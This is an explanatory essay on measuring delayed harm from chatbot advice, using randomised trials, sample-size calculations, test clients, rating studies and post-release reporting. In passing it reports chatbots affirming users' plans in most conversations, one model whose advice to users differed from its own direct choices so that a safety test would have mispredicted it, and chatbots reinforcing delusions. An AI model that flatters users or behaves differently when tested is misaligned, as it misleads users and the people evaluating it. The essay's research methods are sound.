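Schools are a good place to look for delayed harm because exams measure the later outcome objectively. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took a test without any help. KQED reports that the researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to one of three kinds of practice and ran four 90-minute sessions. The sessions covered about 15% of the year's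 mathematics curriculum, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the study.

| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Test grades without help, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, similar to ordinary ChatGPT | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor, which gave hints based on teachers' input | 127% higher | Little or no harm |

Students using GPT Base tended to ask for the answer and copy it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that how much they thought they had learned didn't match their test results, so their ratings would probably not have revealed the problem.

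The trial also shows that an A/B test between two chatbots can miss harm. GPT Tutor beat GPT Base in practice and on the test, so a company comparing only those two would have picked the better one. But without the third group, it would not have found out that GPT Base was worse than no chatbot.

The test came soon after the practice, so this harm was delayed only briefly, and the model was GPT-4 in 2023. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with undergraduates, who studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, then took tests without it. Those who had used AI scored higher immediately and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The immediate test alone would have understated the difference between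 the two kinds of use.

Both results fit the idea that AI harms learning when it does the work that students would have learned from. Neither trial followed students to a final exam months later. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in British classrooms, recommends following students that long and giving each one the same kind of support throughout. In that trial, human tutors worked both with and without an AI that drafted messages for them. The tutors may have picked up good ideas from the AI and used them in the sessions without it, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

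### Whether people act on the advice

Advice can cause delayed harm only if someone follows it, and people can think highly of advice without following it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The prize was real money for the winner.

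People rated the AI almost one standard deviation higher than the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness and persuasiveness. Yet they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was significant. The AI may still have affected donations. The published averages are compatible with anything from a decrease of about £10, a third of what people gave without advice, to an increase of about £1. But the large lead in ratings clearly did not bring a similarly large change in behaviour.

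One reason may be that the AI mostly affirmed users' plans. It did so in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as for the human advisers. But when the researchers gave the model the decision directly, with no user involved, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. A safety test based on those 20 answers would have badly mispredicted the model's advice to real users.

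Maier and colleagues measured behaviour, whereas the 75.6% figure from the British advice trial relies on what people said they had done. Some may have wanted to seem consistent, or counted a walk they would have taken anyway.

Researchers usually compare everyone they assigned to each group, including those who didn't follow the advice, an approach called intention to treat. Comparing only the people who followed the advice with the comparison group would undo the random assignment, because people who follow advice differ from people who don't, as the hobby group showed. Including everyone dilutes the measured effect. If advice worsens an outcome by 0.20 standard deviations for those who follow it and three quarters do, the groups will differ by only 0.15.

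### How many people a trial needs

For an outcome on a scale, such as satisfaction, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting a true difference of size *d*, at 80%. With *d* = 0.20, the trial needs about 393 people per group. If a quarter of them ignore the advice, *d* falls to 0.15 and the trial needs 698 per group.

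For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the number depends on how common it is in each group, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Suppose one person in 1,000 would have a serious illness during the trial without the advice, and the advice doubles this to two in 1,000. The trial would then need 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.001², or about 23,500 people per group.

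| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| d = 0.50 | 63 |
| d = 0.20 | 393 |
| d = 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Harm rises from 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| Harm rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| Harm rises from 0.01% to 0.02% | about 235,000 |

None of the trials described here is close to large enough to detect rare harms. Luettgau and colleagues found that 6% to 8% of participants had noticeably more symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up than before, with similar rates in every group. But if their nine groups were equal in size, only about 256 people chatted about hobbies. The trial would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 12%, and a much smaller chance of detecting a rise to 8%.

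Assigning whole classrooms requires even more students, because students with the same teacher tend to get similar results. With 20 students per class and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, 1,000 students provide about as much information as 510 assigned individually.

Dropout also increases the number of people a trial must recruit. In the sycophancy trial, 15.7% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete all 12 sessions. At that rate, a trial that needs 23,500 people per group at the end has to start with about 27,900 per group. In the group receiving the advice, about 4,400 people would drop out, while the advice would cause about 28 extra cases of harm. If most of those 28 cases were among the people who dropped out, the trial would miss the harm, even though the two groups could have almost identical dropout rates.

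The usual check on dropout is therefore more reassuring for averages than for rare harms. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but their test result matches a comparison of three groups, so it probably left out the people with no chatbot. They included everyone in the analysis, assuming that people's unseen outcomes had nothing to do with why they left. *Tailored to you* reports results only for people who completed all five days. Neither approach helps if people leave because the advice hurt them, so researchers need to contact as many dropouts as they can.

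### Keeping some users on the old version

A university would struggle to recruit 47,000 people, but a large chatbot company already has that many users. When it releases an update, it can run a held-back rollout, keeping a random 1% of users on the old version for six months or a year and comparing the two groups. Facebook's two-year test of its quality rules was similar. Both groups live through the same months, so a stock market crash or a flu season affects them equally.

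The company still has to find out what happened to users. Their conversations contain some of this information, but a user who has been in hospital may not mention it to the chatbot. The company could survey random samples from both groups about their health, money and relationships, or ask for permission to consult their medical or financial records. Some people will refuse, and those who agree may not be typical, though this matters less if the same kinds of people agree in both groups.

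Following users over time requires linking a conversation to a person months later, which companies may have promised not to do. To protect students' privacy, Cachia and colleagues chose not to collect usage data from the Flourish app's servers and asked students to report their own use from a log. The reported average was 3.49 days a week, but the totals for each fortnight work out at only about 2.6. *Tailored to you* let participants have all their data deleted after the researchers had explained the study. Only one person did so, but in a trial of harmful advice, the people with the most reason to ask for deletion might be those whose results matter most.

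Chatbots also change faster than outcomes appear. A company that keeps some users on an old version for two years may release several updates in that time, and the comparison will then measure their combined effect without showing which update was responsible. Keeping a separate group on the previous version at each update would solve this, but the company would have to run many old versions at once, including any with known security flaws.

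Independent trials have the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues ran theirs between January and April 2026 on a model from November 2024. Their result may still apply to newer chatbots, because the behaviour they tested, agreeing with the user, can also occur in those. Kirk and colleagues placed 100 models on their scale of friendship-seeking, where 0 is the unadjusted model they used and 1 is the warmest setting. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28, and users were most attached at around 0.5. A developer could place a new model on the same scale to estimate its effects early, as long as people respond to the new model in the same way.

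### When to stop

Researchers can fairly assign people to one of two advisers if nobody knows which is better, but they may start to find out during the trial. Halfway through a trial with 23,500 people per group, when half the expected cases have occurred, there might be 12 cases of serious illness in the comparison group and 24 in the advised group. If the advice had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. If the researchers continue and the advice is harmful, about 12 more people will fall ill because of it. Stopping would avoid that harm, but the researchers might never learn whether the advice caused the extra cases.

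If researchers check the data repeatedly and act on the first p-value below .05, they will raise many false alarms. With five checks, the chance of at least one such result is about 14% even if the advice is harmless. Medical trials therefore often have an independent committee check the results against limits set in advance, and stopping for harm can require less evidence than stopping for benefit. The CAST researchers stopped part of their heart drug trial early because of excess deaths.

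The researchers can still collect information after stopping the advice if they switch everyone to the safer adviser, warn the people at risk and keep following both groups. A company that withdraws a bad update after a few days could do the same with the users in its A/B test, because it had already assigned them at random. Kirk and colleagues' second study had a similar design, with one conversation and a follow-up a month later.

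Precautions during a trial can also remove the harm it was meant to measure. Luettgau and colleagues had another model check every answer and replace the harmful ones before participants saw them. Without this filter, 22 people, just under 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful answer. The filter was justified, but ordinary users don't have it, so the reassuring results apply only to GPT-4o with the filter. The DeepMind team noticed in a pilot that its chatbot was making emotional conversations more intense, and changed the chatbot's instructions before the main trial.

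No ethics board would let researchers give half their participants a chatbot that recommends bromide as a salt substitute. A trial of advice that specialists already know to be dangerous is also unnecessary, because they can recognise such advice by reading the chatbot's answer.

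## Checking advice without relying on the user's judgement

Specialists can recognise advice they know to be dangerous, but only if they see it. Researchers can obtain advice to check by using a test client, meaning a person or a written case whose needs they already know. They compare the adviser's answer with the correct one.

### One patient and 180 dentists

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had slight decay between two teeth, confined to the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four dentists who helped with the study independently agreed that he didn't need a filling. At every visit he showed the same x-ray and asked for a diagnosis and a treatment recommendation.

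Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. According to Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel's working paper (2017), these dentists each proposed one to six fillings, in 13 different teeth overall, at an average cost of about $550. An unnecessary filling can also cause delayed harm by raising the risk of later decay. A real patient would have gone home with a repaired tooth and no reason to complain. He also could not have learned much from other patients, since 61% of the dentists had no Google rating and 90% had fewer than three.

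Some of these dentists may have been mistaken rather than dishonest. Those who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. This fits the idea that some recommended treatment to fill empty appointments, but dentists who are bad at their job may also have more free appointments because patients avoid them. The 28% also comes from only one patient. He had two even smaller spots of decay and a shadow under an old filling, and although the four reference dentists thought none of these needed treatment, another patient might have produced a different rate.

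The researchers could test only for overtreatment. To test for undertreatment, they would have had to leave someone with a real problem untreated while he visited 180 dentists. Researchers can test a chatbot with a fictional client, so they can check for both.

### Test clients for a health chatbot

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and one with added details such as lab results. Three physicians who co-wrote the study decided how urgently each patient needed care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department. The researchers then submitted each of the 60 cases in 16 variations, changing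 the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lacking insurance.

Half the cases had a single correct answer. In those cases, 93% of the chatbot's answers were right when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, but only 48% were right when the patient needed an emergency department. In the other 33 of 64 emergency answers, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. A person having an asthma attack might find that advice reassuring and press thumbs-up hours before their breathing failed.

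However, the 64 answers cover only two emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. In another test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of the 128 answers understated the urgency. Counting all six emergencies, the failure rate falls from 52% to 17%. Test clients are therefore good at showing which cases a chatbot gets wrong, but the overall failure rate depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. The chatbot also had to pick one of four levels, but in an ordinary conversation it might have added advice about when to seek help sooner.

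Repeating a case with small changes can reveal faults that nobody would notice in a single conversation. Researchers gave a chatbot the case of a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts, with and without normal lab results that had no bearing on how much danger he was in. The chatbot displayed its crisis-line message in all 16 attempts without the results and in none of the 16 with them.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three other models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. This doesn't show that ChatGPT has improved, because the cases differ from Ramaswamy's. But a developer can use a fixed set of cases like this to compare versions of a model without asking users whether they were satisfied.

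### Where experts and users disagree

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated different chatbots' answers to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and scored ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople gave all the chatbots similar, favourable ratings. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. Fifteen raters are far too few to be conclusive, but this is the pattern to expect if users can't judge the medical content.

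In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested investment advice from a chatbot. Participants played investors with set needs, such as a cautious person who wants a steady income. They discussed four companies' shares with the chatbot and then ranked the shares. A financial expert had already scored how well each share suited each investor. The researchers measured how closely the participants' rankings matched the expert's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random rankings.

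One group of participants tried both a conscientious chatbot and an extroverted one. The average match was 0.26 with the conscientious chatbot and 0.12 with the extroverted one. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted one, rating it 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9 (p = 0.005). Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that users preferred the adviser that gave worse advice.

The preference is better established than the difference in quality. Someone who ranks four shares at random will score 0.6 or higher, or −0.6 or lower, roughly 40% of the time. With only 31 people in the group, a gap of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. The greater satisfaction with the extroverted chatbot reported in the abstract wasn't significant across the whole group (p = 0.18). The safer conclusion is that participants preferred a chatbot whose advice was no better. The study also used a small model,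 Llama-3.1 8B.

The expert in this study judged whether a share suited the investor, not whether its price later rose. That is the right standard for detecting delayed harm, because sound advice can turn out badly by chance.

Researchers can test advice for consistency even when experts disagree about the right answer. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) takes real people's answers to the same question about risk on different occasions and measures how much a chatbot's investment advice changes when their answers change. The advice shouldn't change much if the person's circumstances and underlying preferences haven't changed. But a chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice would pass this test.

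*One Size Fits None* (2026) reports a related fault in the models it tested, which based their investment advice mainly on how much risk clients said they would accept and largely ignored their age, income and when they would need the money. A retiree who says she enjoys risk could therefore get a portfolio that exposes her to losses she can't afford. She might well rate it highly because it matches what she asked for.

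### Watching real conversations

Written cases can differ from what real users say. Reiter (2026) excludes studies with pretend patients from *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* because real patients care more about the answer and arrive with their own beliefs. Ramaswamy and colleagues think their cases probably made the task easier, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

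Experts can also monitor real conversations. Reiter describes a trial by Brodeur and colleagues in which physicians watched 100 patients use a Google chatbot before a medical appointment. The physicians could stop a session if they feared harm, but never did. In three cases they gave the patient extra safety information or corrected a minor error. This is reassuring, but even if 3% of such conversations were dangerous enough to stop, a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including none.

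Experts can be misled by AI advice too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI assistance raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%. But when a physician had the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the physician kept their own answer 92% of the time if the AI gave no supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it did. The advice with citations may also have been more convincing in other ways. Still, an audit should record each expert's own answer before showing them the chatbot's, and someone should check the citations.

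### Second opinions

In half his visits to the Zurich dentists, the test client mentioned that he had uploaded his x-ray to a website where dentists give free advice, and was waiting for a reply. Of the dentists who were told this, 26.7% recommended a filling, compared with 28.9% of the others. The difference wasn't significant, so the prospect of a second opinion had little detectable effect on their recommendations.

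An actual second opinion would have been much more useful. If one of the 50 dentists had told him he needed a filling, another chosen at random from the group would have had a 73% chance of disagreeing.

A second chatbot may be less independent than a second dentist. Developers train their models on much of the same text and reward similar kinds of answers, so two models may make the same mistake. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 10,000 questions, and each gives harmful advice on 200 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 4 questions, and comparing their answers would expose about 196 of the first chatbot's mistakes. If they share 120 mistakes, the comparison would expose only 80.

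The shared mistakes also make agreement between the chatbots less reassuring. If their mistakes were unrelated, advice that both give would have a 0.04% chance of being harmful. With 120 shared mistakes, the chance is 1.2%, not much better than the 2% for one chatbot alone. A user who expects two chatbots to check each other could become more confident in the harmful advice.

When a user checks one chatbot's advice against another's and the two disagree, the user still has to decide which is right, and may choose the answer they like better. A pharmacist or a toxicology reference would usually be a better check on medical advice, because either is less likely to be wrong in the same way as the first chatbot.

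### Testing the ratings themselves

Researchers could also test how well ratings distinguish harmful advice from sound advice. The design here is an illustration, not a published study. Unlike the tasks that Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators, it would need advice whose damage users can't see. It could work like this:

1. Specialists choose questions that have a tempting answer with a documented late side effect.
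2. They pair each harmful answer with a sound one. Both appear to solve the immediate problem, and they are similar in length, tone and confidence.
3. Volunteers imagine that they asked the question and rate both answers, in random order, without acting on either.
4. The researchers then tell the volunteers which answers were harmful and why, and check that they have understood.

The last step, debriefing, is essential because a volunteer who remembered the claim that bromide can replace table salt but forgot the correction would be worse off for having taken part.

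The score is the share of comparisons in which the harmful answer gets the lower rating, with each tie counting as half. Guessing gives a score of 50%, and a lower score means that users prefer the harmful advice. Suppose the researchers collect 400 comparisons for each of three types of pair:

| Difference between the answers | Sound answer preferred | Tie | Harmful answer preferred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
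| Harmful answer has an obvious error | 280 | 60 | 60 | 77.5% |
| Harmful answer has a late side effect | 160 | 80 | 160 | 50% |
| Harmful answer has a late side effect and is more reassuring | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40% |

The obvious errors test whether the volunteers were paying attention, because a score of 50% could otherwise just mean that they weren't. A score of 40% means that a developer who chose the higher-rated answer in each pair, and tossed a coin for ties, would choose the harmful one 60% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

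The same score can describe thumbs-up clicks from users who see only one answer each:

score = 50% + (approval of sound advice − approval of harmful advice) / 2

If users approve of 80% of sound advice and 90% of harmful advice, as in an earlier example, the score is 45%. By the same standards as for a trial, distinguishing this from 50% would take about 780 independent comparisons if there were no ties. The comparisons should cover many different pairs, since a thousand people rating the same five pairs would mostly show how people react to those five.

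Matching the answers too carefully could make the test unrealistic. If harmful answers are usually more confident than sound ones, removing that difference also removes part of what affects real ratings. Researchers could instead have a chatbot answer each question many times and ask specialists to sort the answers into harmful and sound. They would then pair the answers without editing them, so that volunteers see the same differences real users do. Comparing the results with those from the matched answers would show how much the chatbot's style contributes to the problem.

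A developer could use this test to learn which known harms its ratings are likely to miss, and whether to give any weight to a high rating for, say, pension advice. The test wouldn't find new harmful advice. It covers only immediate ratings, because the volunteers never follow the advice. They may also read more carefully than ordinary users, in which case the score would be too favourable.

### Reports of harm after release

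A trial can miss rare side effects of a medicine, so regulators keep collecting reports after it goes on sale. A report shows only that somebody suspected a connection. To find patterns, analysts often calculate the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of each medicine's reports that involve a particular problem. *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset* notes that the UK medicines regulator uses this measure.

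Suppose a similar database for chatbots contained these reports:

| | Poisoning | Other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 30 | 3,570 | 3,600 |

PRR = (12 / 400) / (30 / 3,600) = 3.6

Poisoning makes up 3% of the reports about chatbot A and 0.83% of the reports about the others, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of about 3.6. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* treats a result as a warning signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, the chi-squared value is at least 4, and the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1. The last two conditions guard against chance results. Chatbot A meets all four, with 12 cases, a chi-squared value of about 16 and a confidence interval from 1.9 to 7.0, so someone should read the 12 reports and the conversations behind them.

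The signal doesn't show that chatbot A causes more poisonings, because the table leaves out how many people use each chatbot. If chatbot A has 10 million users and the others have 15 million between them, A has 1.2 reported poisonings per million users and the others have 2. Poisoning stands out in A's reports only because A has few reports of anything else.

The PRR can also miss a real problem. If another 800 people report that chatbot A encouraged their delusions, poisoning falls to 1% of its reports and the PRR drops to 1.2, even though the number of poisoning reports hasn't changed. And if every chatbot gives the same dangerous advice, the PRR will be close to 1, because it only compares chatbots with one another. Analysts could partly avoid this by comparing types of advice instead, such as advice on supplements with advice on exercise.

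Under-reporting is a particular problem for delayed harm. Suppose a chatbot's advice injures 1,000 people, one in five connects the injury with the advice, and one in twenty of those files a report. The database would contain only 10 cases. If people under-report poisoning equally for all chatbots, the PRR hardly changes. But a news story about one chatbot may lead people to report poisoning from it more often, which could create a signal even if the harm hasn't changed.

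### Where people can report harm

The UK and many other countries have rules for reporting harm from medicines and medical devices, but as of April 2026, Reiter knew of no comparable government requirement for chatbots. A Virginia Division of Legislative Services report, *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), also lists incident reporting as something commercial chatbots lack. Users can complain to the company, but Reiter points out that companies treat this feedback as commercially sensitive. He suggests requiring companies to report safety problems and giving users an easy way to do so.

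People can voluntarily report harm from AI through several channels. The Human Line Project publishes stories from users and the media, and the AI Incident Database has a larger but less carefully edited collection. Doctors can publish case reports, as they did with the man who had bromism. Reiter considers case reports probably more accurate than entries on the two websites, but coverage is uneven, and most people don't know that the databases exist. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, also investigates incidents. It ranked chatbot misuse as the top health technology hazard of 2026, according to Health Tech World's *AI chatbot risks top health tech hazard report* (2026). The ranking isn't a count of injuries, because it also draws on surveys and published research.

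Even the number of incidents can be misleading. *AI Chatbots Found to Dispense Inaccurate and Potentially Harmful Medical Advice* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a study that found many problematic chatbot answers. The entry's AI-generated classification is "incident" rather than "potential risk", partly because so many people use chatbots for health questions. That may be a reasonable guess, but a problematic answer in a study doesn't show that anyone was injured, and a PRR calculated from a mixture of such answers and actual injuries would mean very little.

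### Linking advice to records

Health records can reveal harm that patients never report. Reiter describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for example by reinforcing delusions or mania. These cases involved fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients, but this figure can't be used as the risk for chatbot users, because many patients may never have used a chatbot and others may have used one without anyone recording it. The notes also can't show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

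A stronger method would link conversations to medical or financial records, with the user's consent. Neither the user nor the doctor would then have to suspect the chatbot. Suzy's records would show her higher Medicare premium and her pension payments, and analysts could compare both with those of similar people who received different advice.

People who ask a chatbot about chest pain are already more likely to end up in hospital, so it is difficult to find similar people to compare them with. Randomised rollouts avoid this problem. Chatbots also create some useful comparisons by accident, because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose 100,000 consenting users ask about a supplement and, by chance, 20,000 of them get an answer that leaves out an important warning. Over the next six months, 60 of those 20,000 go into hospital (0.30%), compared with 160 of the 80,000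 who got the warning (0.20%). The group without the warning had about 20 more admissions than it would have had at the other group's rate, though none of the 60 patients could tell whether theirs was one of the extra ones.

If the warning made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. But checking 1,000 combinations of advice and illness would produce about seven such gaps by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which searches Japanese reports of drug side effects, adds a statistical correction for this to the usual proportional reporting ratio (PRR) thresholds. Analysts of chatbot advice would need a similar correction, and should confirm any signal in new data.

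Record linkage can find common harms that leave a record, such as a hospital admission or a missed payment. It will miss harms that nobody records, such as a lost friendship. It may also miss harm among people who refuse consent, and it will take years to find a pension mistake.

### Harms nobody is looking for

The doctors who treated the man with bromism asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, in effect using a test client. They knew what to ask because he was already their patient. Any toxicologist could have written the same test years earlier, but only after imagining that someone might try to remove chloride from their diet.

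Experts and test writers mainly find harms they already know to look for. Reports and linked records can reveal harms that nobody predicted, but only after people have been hurt. A developer can then turn each confirmed case into a test and run it on every new version of the chatbot before release.
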